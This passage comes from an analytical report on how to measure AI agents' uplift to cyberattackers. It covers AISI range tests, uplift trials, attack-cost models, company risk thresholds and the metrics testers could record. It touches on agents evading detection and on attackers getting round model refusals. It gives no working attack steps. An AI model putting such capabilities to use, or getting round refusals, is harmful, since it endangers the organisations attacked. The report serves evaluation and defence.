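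The estimate also assumes that the expert succeeds, whereas the April version of Mythos Preview failed in 7 out of 10 attempts. Suppose that every attempt takes 10 hours and has an independent 30% chance of success. An attacker who makes one attempt after another will need about 33 hours on average, compared with the expert's 20, but an attacker who makes ten attempts at once has a 97% chance of success within 10 hours.

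A lone expert is also the wrong baseline for amateurs, and for criminal teams that already have scripts for common networks and might need much less than 20 hours. Zorz reports that AISI also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, although it noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

### Alerts without anyone to answer them

AISI says The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so stealth did not affect a model's results. AISI's posts on these ranges report completed steps and tokens, but not alerts. For Zero Energy, the press reported successes, times, tokens and costs. Thesis9 concludes that the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

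Defenders could change the results greatly. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the agent and removing it permanently. A 15.4-hour attack would then succeed about 20% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack about 1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra look equally capable of completing Zero Energy when there are no defenders, but the faster model would be far more dangerous against this team, even if both were equally easy to detect in any given hour.

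Much would depend on the defending team. Human testers from the American cybersecurity agency CISA broke into both a water facility and a government organisation. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the water facility quickly isolated the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts.

AISI has recorded detection in one exercise, though not on a range. It ran AI agents on a copy of its own research platform with the same detection systems as the real one. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a way to reach other people's data for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it as abnormal, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The NCSC's view that agents are noisy may therefore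 be true only for organisations with good enough monitoring. AISI doesn't say how long detection took.

Tests by other organisations also suggest that agents are not very stealthy. *AgentCyberRange*, a June 2026 study by Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that agents "leave warning signals under defensive pressure" and perform very differently from one run to the next. In later tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%.

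AISI has planned to add defences to its ranges since at least February 2025. In a talk that month, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said that older hacking tests represented defensive monitoring poorly and described plans to include defensive tools. In April 2026 AISI said its future ranges would have active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response, and in May it repeated that it was adding active defences.

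Zero Energy implements part of this plan with automated protection on its machines, but it still has no team that watches for intruders and responds to them. AISI's next version will test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. That will separate the time needed to break in from the time needed afterwards, but a realistic detection window also requires someone trying to stop the attack.

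### The NCSC's response

On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said in a blog post by Peter Haigh that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. It also wants them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

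This advice is mainly about keeping intruders out. Zero Energy can't show how well it would work, because the setup error started the models inside the network. Quick updates are still worthwhile because most real attackers use known weaknesses, but they can't fix a weakness that only the attacker knows about.

A week earlier, the NCSC had said that good standard practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Zero Energy followed many standard practices, but the Astra models still took control in every completed run. These findings are consistent as long as real attackers use weaker models than AISI does, which may not last. If downloadable models stay about four months behind the best closed ones, and the same lag applies to attacks on whole networks, attackers could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, without OpenAI's safeguards, by about March 2027.

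## Comparing attackers with and without AI

Measuring the time AI saves an attacker requires knowing or estimating how long the same attacker would take without it. Incident data has no comparison group, and AISI's published range results include no timed human attacks on the same networks. Researchers have tried to make the comparison with models built on expert estimates and with trials in which only some participants get AI.

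### Estimating a year of attacks

The model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 calculates expected yearly losses in nine scenarios. Each scenario combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method. In the simplest, amateurs trick small companies into paying altered invoices. In the most advanced, a leading state's best hackers steal weapons designs. The calculation is the same in all nine:

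expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

In their worked example, ten ransomware gangs of ten people each attack small and medium-sized companies without AI. Each gang makes 200 attempts, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of about $102 million a year. To get the 6.4%, the researchers divided the attack into steps using the MITRE ATT&CK categories, estimated the chance of success at each step and multiplied the estimates. The result is low, even though every step is at least 50% likely to succeed, because an attacker has to get through all of them.

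To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers collected estimates of how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from one of two public hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

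The results distinguish several kinds of uplift. Volume uplift is the growth in the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely number of gangs rose from 10 to about 12 with the AI of late 2025. If each gang also went from 200 attempts to 250 (an invented figure), total attempts would rise from 2,000 to 3,000, a volume uplift of 1.5. The estimate of 12 gangs is very uncertain, with a 5th percentile of about 4 and a 95th of about 58.

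Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. Target uplift, which has no formula, is the extent to which AI lets attackers take on larger or better-defended victims.

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in invoice fraud by amateurs. It raised the probability of success in all but two scenarios. The researchers found no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware gangs to shift to large companies. Which of the four factors contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

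In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected losses fell. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But the simulated estimates also tended to have narrower ranges than the baseline, with less weight on extreme losses, which by itself lowers the average. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in losses were much larger than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large. The estimates for the eight scenarios without human experts may therefore understate the uplift. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and AI has improved a great deal since they ran the model.

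### Where time enters the model

The paper's abstract lists speed among the things AI improves, but none of the four factors is a length of time. One of the benchmarks ranks tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, which measures difficulty, as AISI's time horizons do.

Time saved affects the results only through the experts' reasoning. Several human experts said that finding weaknesses and writing the code to exploit them takes up most of a gang's time, so AI could allow many more attempts. Others doubted that gangs would want to attack more often, because frequent attacks attract attention. For one risky step inside the network, some thought working faster would help intruders avoid detection, while others replied that speed matters less against automated defences.

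We can't tell from volume uplift whether victims have less time to respond. Suppose a gang has ten members who each work 230 days a year, and it makes 200 attempts a year. Each attempt then takes 11.5 person-days. If AI halves that, the gang can make 400 attempts a year. The volume uplift is 2 whether the gang saves the time during preparation or inside the victim's network, but victims have less time to respond only in the second case.

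The model also leaves out how defenders might respond to AI, partly because the researchers expect attackers to adopt it faster.

### Unpatched weaknesses as a queue

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi et al., 2026) does include the speed of defenders, though at an earlier point. It models a system's unpatched weaknesses as a queue. New weaknesses join the queue, and each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Defenders have a fixed patching capacity, while attackers exploit more weaknesses when the queue is longer.

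The model compares three cases. In the second and third, AI quadruples the rates at which weaknesses appear and attackers exploit them. AI also speeds up patching, but only in the second case. The rates are per unit of time, and the average backlog is a percentage of a reference level.

| Case | New weaknesses | Patching capacity | Exploits | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 42.48% |
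| AI speeds up both sides equally | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 42.48% |
| AI speeds up only the attackers' side | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 80.54% |

When attackers and defenders both work four times as fast, each weakness is as likely as before to be patched in time, and the backlog stays the same size. But four times as many weaknesses pass through the queue each month, so attackers exploit four times as many. When only the attackers speed up, exploits rise more than sixfold, because defenders can patch a much smaller share of the new weaknesses.

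The published figures aren't quite consistent, though. In the long run, every new weakness must be either patched or exploited. In the third case, 20 appear and defenders can patch at most 2.5, so attackers should exploit at least 17.5, rather than 13.23. If the defenders always worked at full capacity, the three cases would give 2.5, 10 and 17.5 exploits. The pattern is much the same, with a fourfold rise from the first case to the second and a sevenfold rise from the first to the third, so the argument holds even if the exact numbers are wrong.

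More importantly, the finding that equal acceleration leads to more exploits depends on AI also increasing the supply of new weaknesses. If new weaknesses kept appearing at the original rate of 5 while attackers and defenders both worked four times as fast, the defenders could patch 10 and would keep the queue almost empty, so exploits would nearly disappear. AI might quadruple the supply if developers use it to write much more code or if researchers keep finding old flaws faster. But a given program has a limited number of flaws, and faster discovery may eventually use them up.

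In the model, spare patching capacity also greatly reduces how many weaknesses attackers exploit. In another example, 100 weaknesses appear per unit of time. Attackers exploit about 7 of them if defenders can patch exactly 100 in that time, and fewer than one if defenders can patch 200.

All these rates are illustrative. Yun and colleagues did test their general approach on records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software, and it closely reproduced how the backlog of unpatched flaws varied. But those records show when people found and patched each flaw, and they give little evidence of how often criminals exploited the flaws or how much AI helped.

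The queue contains only weaknesses, so it does not track intruders who are already inside. An exploit in this model is at most the start of an intrusion, and the detection window begins only then. The film comparison applies to that window too. If AI made both intruders and the teams that detect and contain them exactly four times as fast, defenders would stop the same share of intrusions and would suffer more harm in a year only if there were more intrusions.

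### Trials with people

A randomised trial can measure uplift with much less guesswork. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks, and record who succeeds and how long they take. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally skilled on average, so a large enough difference in results is good evidence of AI's effect.

The group without AI should keep its other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with 153 novices. Everyone could use ordinary online resources such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked one group's access to AI models. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to ordinary internet access. It found no significant effect on its main outcome.

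*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that applied the same approach to cybersecurity. RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with some technical background. Half of them had access to leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up an attack.

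Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, taking about 55% less time, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, taking about 29% less. The differences in speed and most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant.

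The trial was too small to rule out either a large benefit from AI or none. If half the participants were novices, each group had about 40 of them. Suppose 30% of the novices in one group and 48% in the other finished. With groups that small, a gap of 18 points or more would appear by chance about one time in ten even if AI made no difference.

Another weakness of the speed figures is that they cover only people who finished. Suppose two out of ten novices can finish without AI, in 3 hours each. With AI, the same two finish in 1.5 hours, and four others who would otherwise have failed finish in 6 hours. The average time among finishers rises from 3 hours to 4.5, even though AI helped all six. Comparing the share of each group that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on avoids this problem.

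Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups. A criminal using a model without safeguards would not lose that time. Most participants also lacked the months of practice at getting round refusals that a criminal might have.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started, rather than making them better at every task.

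### The same challenges three months later

The trial's results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of the same team gave the challenges to Anthropic's agent Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its operators gave it simple instructions that required hardly any hacking knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck.

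The human participants had eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges. The agent would save more than seven hours for a novice who would have needed more than eight, but there is no T0 to compare with if the novice would never have finished. The comparison was not randomised, but the difference on the harder challenges is so large that small differences between the groups could hardly explain it.

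The models improved between the studies, and the agent in the second study did the work itself, whereas participants in the earlier trial had used AI as a chatbot and carried out its suggestions. The second study doesn't show which change mattered more, or how much time AI would save a skilled attacker, who might have solved the same challenges quickly without it.

A model once used progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. Real intruders can do the same if a company hasn't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. In a timed test, though, this leftover progress makes the second model look faster than it is.

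### A novice and a competition

A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), reported more mixed results. One of its two authors used an AI agent framework to attempt five tasks from an Austrian hacking competition. She was a computer science student with about six years' experience running computer systems but none in hacking. The study compared her times with those reported by people who had tried the same tasks, 29 of whom answered a survey.

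| Task | Novice with AI | Average in the survey | People in the survey group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7 h | 1 h 47 min | 18 |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1 h | 50 min | 7 |
| Nokia | 1 h | 2 h 17 min | 10 |
| KDF_Dream | Unsolved after 10 h | 3 h 15 min | 4 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4 h | 7 h 40 min | 4 |

She solved four of the five and was faster than average on two. This shows that a beginner with AI could keep up with more experienced competitors on some tasks, but not how much time AI saved her, because nobody knows how she would have done without it. Some of the comparison group may also have used AI, since only 31% said they had no experience of using it in their work.

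On CorpoFeed, she made 19 attempts averaging about 22 minutes each, while the survey group averaged between four and five attempts of about 55 minutes. Her attempts were shorter, but she needed so many more that the task took her almost four times as long. AI agents that issue commands quickly can also lose time by needing more attempts. The study mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026.

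The NeuroGrid competition was a larger comparison, with professional-level tasks. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams each attempted at least one of the competition's 36 challenges over 72 hours. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams. People supervised the AI teams, so the result is about humans working with AI, as in the RAND trial.

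AI's advantage in the number of challenges solved was smaller among better teams. According to Hack The Box, which ran the competition, the top 5% of AI teams solved 1.69 times as many challenges as their human counterparts. Elite AI teams also completed challenges three to four times as fast. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. AI seems to have helped the strongest teams work faster more than it helped them solve more challenges.

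But the teams were not randomly assigned. Those that entered with an AI agent had to connect it to the competition's systems, which may have put off less skilled or less committed people. If so, AI teams would have done better than average even without AI. Randomly assigning professional teams would solve this problem, but skilled people are expensive and hard to recruit. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial with the best state hackers attacking espionage targets.

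### From one faster stage to a faster attack

A trial may show that AI makes people twice as fast at a task, but a whole attack will usually speed up by less. If a stage takes up a share p of an attack's total time T, and AI makes that stage s times as fast, the new total is

T × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose an intruder needs 10 hours from initial access to the end of a data theft: 1 hour to explore the network, 2 to steal passwords, 1 to reach the right machine and 6 to copy the data.

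| Change | New total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords becomes 10 times as fast | 8 h 12 min | 18% |
| Stealing passwords takes no time at all | 8 h | 20% |
| Copying data becomes twice as fast | 7 h | 30% |
| Everything except copying takes no time at all | 6 h | 40% |

Stealing passwords takes a fifth of the attack's time, so speeding it up can't save more than a fifth of the total. Doubling the speed of copying would save more than making password theft instant, but AI may not be able to speed up copying much if the victim's internet connection is the limit.

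By the same formula, the 2.2-fold speedup for novices in the RAND trial would make a whole attack about 22% shorter if it applied to tasks that take up 40% of the attack. But even a small saving can matter. A security team that needs 9 hours to detect and contain an intruder would stop the 10-hour theft, but not the one that takes 8 hours and 12 minutes.

The time an attack takes is the sum of the times of its stages, but its chance of success is the product of their chances of success. In the ransomware model, raising the chance of success at any one stage by a fifth therefore raises the whole attack's chance of success by a fifth, however little time that stage takes. A short stage can matter a lot if most attackers fail there.

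Time saved can understate AI uplift, especially for novices, because the formula assumes that the attacker could complete every stage without AI. If a beginner would have given up at a first stage that takes experts ten minutes, AI help with that stage can make a complete attack possible. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend focusing measurement on "key bottleneck tasks", where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

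## What tests of AI agents should record

In March 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, published a method for testing models that focuses on the bottlenecks in an attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* argues that the main danger is a steep drop in the resources an attack requires. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take experts months, which has kept most attackers from trying. AI that made this stage quick would matter far more than AI that sped up a stage that was already quick.

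The method has four steps:

1. Choose typical kinds of attack. The researchers studied more than 12,000 records of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven kinds, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort and knowledge, using Mandiant's incident timelines and a survey of experts.
3. Test how far a model lowers the cost of those stages.
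4. Combine the results into a score for the change in the cost of attacks.

For the third step, the researchers suggest measuring how long the model takes compared with people or ordinary tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets.

The researchers compare the final score to a measure of inflation, which tracks the price of a basket of goods. That basket becomes outdated when people switch to cheaper goods, and attackers would presumably switch to attacks that had become easier. If AI made unknown flaws easy to find, attacks that use them would no longer be rare. The researchers therefore planned to keep updating their own basket.

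Their first results are now mostly of historical interest. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough abilities. But they published success rates, not times, so the test supports their claim about abilities better than their claim about speed.

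### How much uplift is "material"

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for how much help to attackers is too much. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker beyond what other public tools offer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Amazon gives no number for "material". Of the 12 companies in that review, eight scored 10% or less on setting quantitative thresholds.

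A few companies have used numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, list four examples:

- Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure.
- Meta's threshold includes finding flaws that would take expert teams a month or more, for much less money or in a short time.
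- OpenAI's 2023 draft had a threshold for models that more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key hacking tasks, for example by making them over twice as fast. OpenAI later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.
- xAI, another AI company, put numbers on the harm instead of the help to attackers. It defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

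Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. In the RAND trial, the speedup from AI was more than twofold for novices who finished a challenge but less than twofold for technical participants. Under a twofold threshold, the AI would therefore have counted as dangerous when used by novices but not by technical participants. Neither speedup was statistically significant, so the trial could not establish whether the AI exceeded the threshold for either group. Jackson and colleagues want companies to replace yes-or-no limits with probabilities that they update as evidence arrives. A company might then report a 60% chance that its model makes novices at least twice as fast.

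The baseline also matters. Jackson and colleagues object that many companies compare a new model with existing AI rather than with people working without AI. Suppose each new model makes attackers 1.5 times as fast as the one before. No model crosses a twofold threshold, yet after four models attackers are about five times as fast as they were without AI. A company deciding whether to release one more model has good reason to ask what that model adds, but testers need a baseline without AI to find out how much AI as a whole has helped attackers.

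A threshold can also have little connection to the test meant to trigger it. Magic committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities once they scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark, which does not measure whether attackers' costs have fallen tenfold. The review of safety frameworks found this choice seemingly arbitrary because Magic did not explain how the benchmark related to the risk.

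Zhang argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that testers should describe the attacker before they start, including the attacker's skill, money and available time. Otherwise nobody can say whether a model should get five attempts at a task or 100. One attacker category Zhang quotes from RAND is a single professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on AISI's Zero Energy range, that person could afford about 60 attempts. If a model rarely succeeds, a test with only five attempts could badly underestimate what such an attacker would achieve with it.

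### What the proposed successors to breakout time leave out

Columbus lists six measures that could replace breakout time. Two describe attackers: how fast they issue commands and the hand-off time between groups. Columbus classes the other four as defenders' measures: the time for each stage of a response, "mean time to defense", "damage-to-discovery", and how quickly an organisation can shut down its own AI agents.

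Most of these measures would be useless in a test without defenders. Hand-off time also requires two groups of attackers. That leaves only command rate, which is a poor guide to how soon an agent reaches its goal. Columbus says that no single measure on the list shows whether a security team can contain an attack before the damage is done. A test would therefore need to record several measures of the same run.

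| Quantity | What it would reveal | What it would cost to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time for each stage | Where defenders have time to act | Little for the agent, a lot for a human comparison |
| Human attention | How many attacks one person could run at once | Little if the agent works alone, otherwise paid participants and observers |
| Money spent | Which attacks are worth attempting | Very little |
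| Alerts before harm | Whether defenders could have known in time | Detection software and people to check the alerts |
| Success against active defenders | Whether the attack works on a staffed network | Skilled defenders for every run |
| Spread across runs | How often a given security team would be too late | More runs |

**Elapsed time.** Timing each stage of an attack is an older idea than AI agents. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* explains that dwell time did not show what an intruder had been doing, so the company defined times for separate stages, including breakout time. An agent's logs normally include the time of every action, but stages can be hard to separate because agents go back and forth between them. It would be easier to record when the agent first does certain things, such as reaching a second machine, opening a sensitive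 file or copying data out. These events also match the ones timed in incident reports.

**Human attention.** *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes attacks in which a person works with AI from attacks that AI carries out from start to finish. Many real attacks fall between the two, and recording the minutes of human attention would show where. Testers should also record when the agent needs help, because an operator who gives an hour of instructions at the start can then sleep, but one who must spend a minute on an approval every hour can't.

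Testers should include failed attempts when they calculate the cost of a success. If each attempt costs $40 and 10% succeed, a success costs $400 on average. Testers should also publish the number of tokens used, since prices change and an attacker may run a downloaded model on private machines.

**Alerts.** Testers have measured these before. MITRE, which publishes the ATT&CK catalogue, imitated a real criminal attack to test security companies' monitoring services, without telling them the scenario in advance. CrowdStrike reports that its service took four minutes on average to detect the activity and was 6 to 11 times as fast as its competitors, which would put them at about 24 to 44 minutes. The attack was meant to be the same for every company, so the time to an alert depends heavily on the defender's software and staff. A tester who used only one security product could make an agent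 look stealthier or noisier than it would be against others.

Active defenders would make a test much more realistic, but also much more expensive. Twelve runs of 15 hours each, with three defenders always on duty, would require 540 hours of skilled work. The defenders would also learn the network and the agent's habits, so later runs would be easier for them unless the testers kept bringing in new teams.

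Testers could learn much of the same from alerts alone. For example, they could have an agent attack the same network five times, with nobody responding, and record when the first serious alert appears and when the agent does harm.

| Run | First serious alert | Harm | A team that needs 5 h to contain | A team that needs 10 h to contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 h | 8 h | In time | Too late |
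| 2 | 2 h | 13 h | In time | In time |
| 3 | 3 h | 20 h | In time | In time |
| 4 | 6 h | 10 h | Too late | Too late |
| 5 | None | 15 h | Too late | Too late |

If both teams act on the alert immediately, the faster one prevents harm in three runs and the slower one in two. A team that needed 28 hours, about as long as DIVD took, would not prevent it in any run. Any organisation that knew its containment time could make the same calculation. The result would be only an estimate, because a real agent might try something else when defenders began to block it, and real defenders might overlook the alert.

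**Spread across runs.** Neither the best time nor the median is enough for this calculation. Testers who have already made several runs can publish all the times at no extra cost, including how long each failed run lasted. More runs also cost little compared with building a range. At $168 each, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, while AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range.

### Why measure in time at all

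Incident reports and security teams already measure time in minutes, hours and days. For example, according to Dark Reading's *Breakout Time*, the most sophisticated organisations try to meet the deadlines in the 1-10-60 rule. A team with such targets can compare them directly with the times from a test, whereas knowing that a model solved 22% of a set of challenges is much less useful to it.

DeepMind's framework includes a similar complaint, that defenders can't work out what to do from a high score in a hacking exercise. They could learn more from how long an agent spends on each stage. If it spends nine of its ten hours searching for valuable data, for example, defenders could gain a lot by making the data harder to find or by watching for the search.

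Recording time also lets researchers check tests against real attacks. If agents take 15 hours to attack simulated networks but three hours to attack real ones, the simulations are probably harder than the networks that criminals attack. Success rates are harder to check this way, because incident responders seldom hear about failed attacks.

But the comparison works only if both times end at the same event. AISI's time for Zero Energy ends when the agent gains administrative control of the research systems, while Unit 42's time to exfiltration ends with confirmed data theft, so comparing the two would show little about how realistic the range is.

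### Why time is not enough

An agent's elapsed time depends partly on the computers involved. Suppose an agent takes ten hours, seven of them waiting for the model to produce its next step and three waiting for the target's systems to respond. If the company that runs the model doubles its speed, the attack takes six and a half hours, although the model is no more capable. Running more agents can also shorten the attack. Ten agents that divide the work might finish in two hours, using 20 hours of agent time in total. Testers can account for most of these effects by reporting how many agents ran, how fast the model produced its output and how long the agents spent waiting for the target. Without those details, a shorter time could reflect a better model, faster chips or a bigger budget.

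Some attackers also don't want to hurry. The espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had a median dwell time of 122 days, and a spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's email has little use for an agent that finishes within hours. Suppose one agent completes a theft in ten hours and defenders catch it 60% of the time, while another takes ten days and defenders catch it 10% of the time. The first agent would score higher on a test that measures only time, but many spies would choose the second.

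Stealth needs its own measurements because a model that is good at exploiting software flaws may not be equally good at avoiding detection, or the reverse. In DeepMind's 2025 test, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and related skills, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. The researchers thought the stealth tasks might require fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. In Irregular's 2026 tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws than at evasion. The two sets of tasks differ, so the scores don't show how much either skill improved. Testers could run each model twice, once with instructions to be quick and once to stay hidden, and publish both results.

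When attacks take less time, attackers can also go after new victims, which a comparison of attack times would miss. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that a shortage of skilled human labour has limited the number of attacks, since there are far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. Many companies with weak security have avoided attack because they weren't worth an attacker's effort. In a British government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

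Suppose a criminal could expect to make $1,000 from attacking a small company, after allowing for the chance of failure. If the attack takes a skilled person three days at $500 a day, it loses money, so the criminal doesn't attack. If an agent can do it for $170, the criminal expects to make $830. The important change for this company is that it gets attacked at all. Its security team would learn little from comparing the agent's time with a human's, because no one would have attacked without the agent.

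Murphy and Stone's evidence for the labour shortage is mostly indirect. They infer it from how badly many companies defend themselves and how few people have the skills to attack them. They also say that fear of prosecution has held attackers back, and cheaper AI would not necessarily remove that fear. But their argument is a good reason to record money and human attention as well as time, since both affect which attacks are worth attempting.

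### Can speed be separated from ability?

DeepMind's framework treats "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, as a separate risk from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* says the same collaboration between people and AI makes existing attackers more efficient and increases the number of people who could attack.

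Saving attackers time is hard to separate from giving them new abilities, because every attacker eventually runs out of time or money. Suppose finding a certain kind of flaw takes an expert 90 days. A government agency can wait that long, but a criminal who has to earn something within three weeks can't. If AI makes the work ten times as fast, it takes nine days. That saves the agency 81 days on work it could already do, and it makes the work possible for the criminal.

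The distinction between added speed and a new ability still makes sense for a particular attacker with known limits on time and money. If that attacker would have succeeded within those limits without AI, the gain is speed. Otherwise it is a new ability. AI may only make the best-funded groups faster while giving everyone else new abilities, which is another reason to describe the attacker in advance, as Zhang recommends.

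The Zero Energy results are a problem even for that narrower statement, because the two Astra models did original security research as well as applying known methods quickly. If experts could have made the same discoveries with enough time, the models would save them time, but perhaps so much that few attackers could have managed without it.

AISI could help settle this by giving several expert teams the same network, the same starting access and ordinary tools without AI, and letting them work for a few weeks. If most teams succeeded, AISI could compare their times with the models' 15 and 43 hours. If they all failed, that would be strong evidence that the models had abilities that even skilled attackers lack, at least on that timescale. Five teams of four people working for three weeks would use 60 person-weeks of expert labour, which would cost far more than AISI spent on running the models,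 but no existing measurement can replace this experiment.
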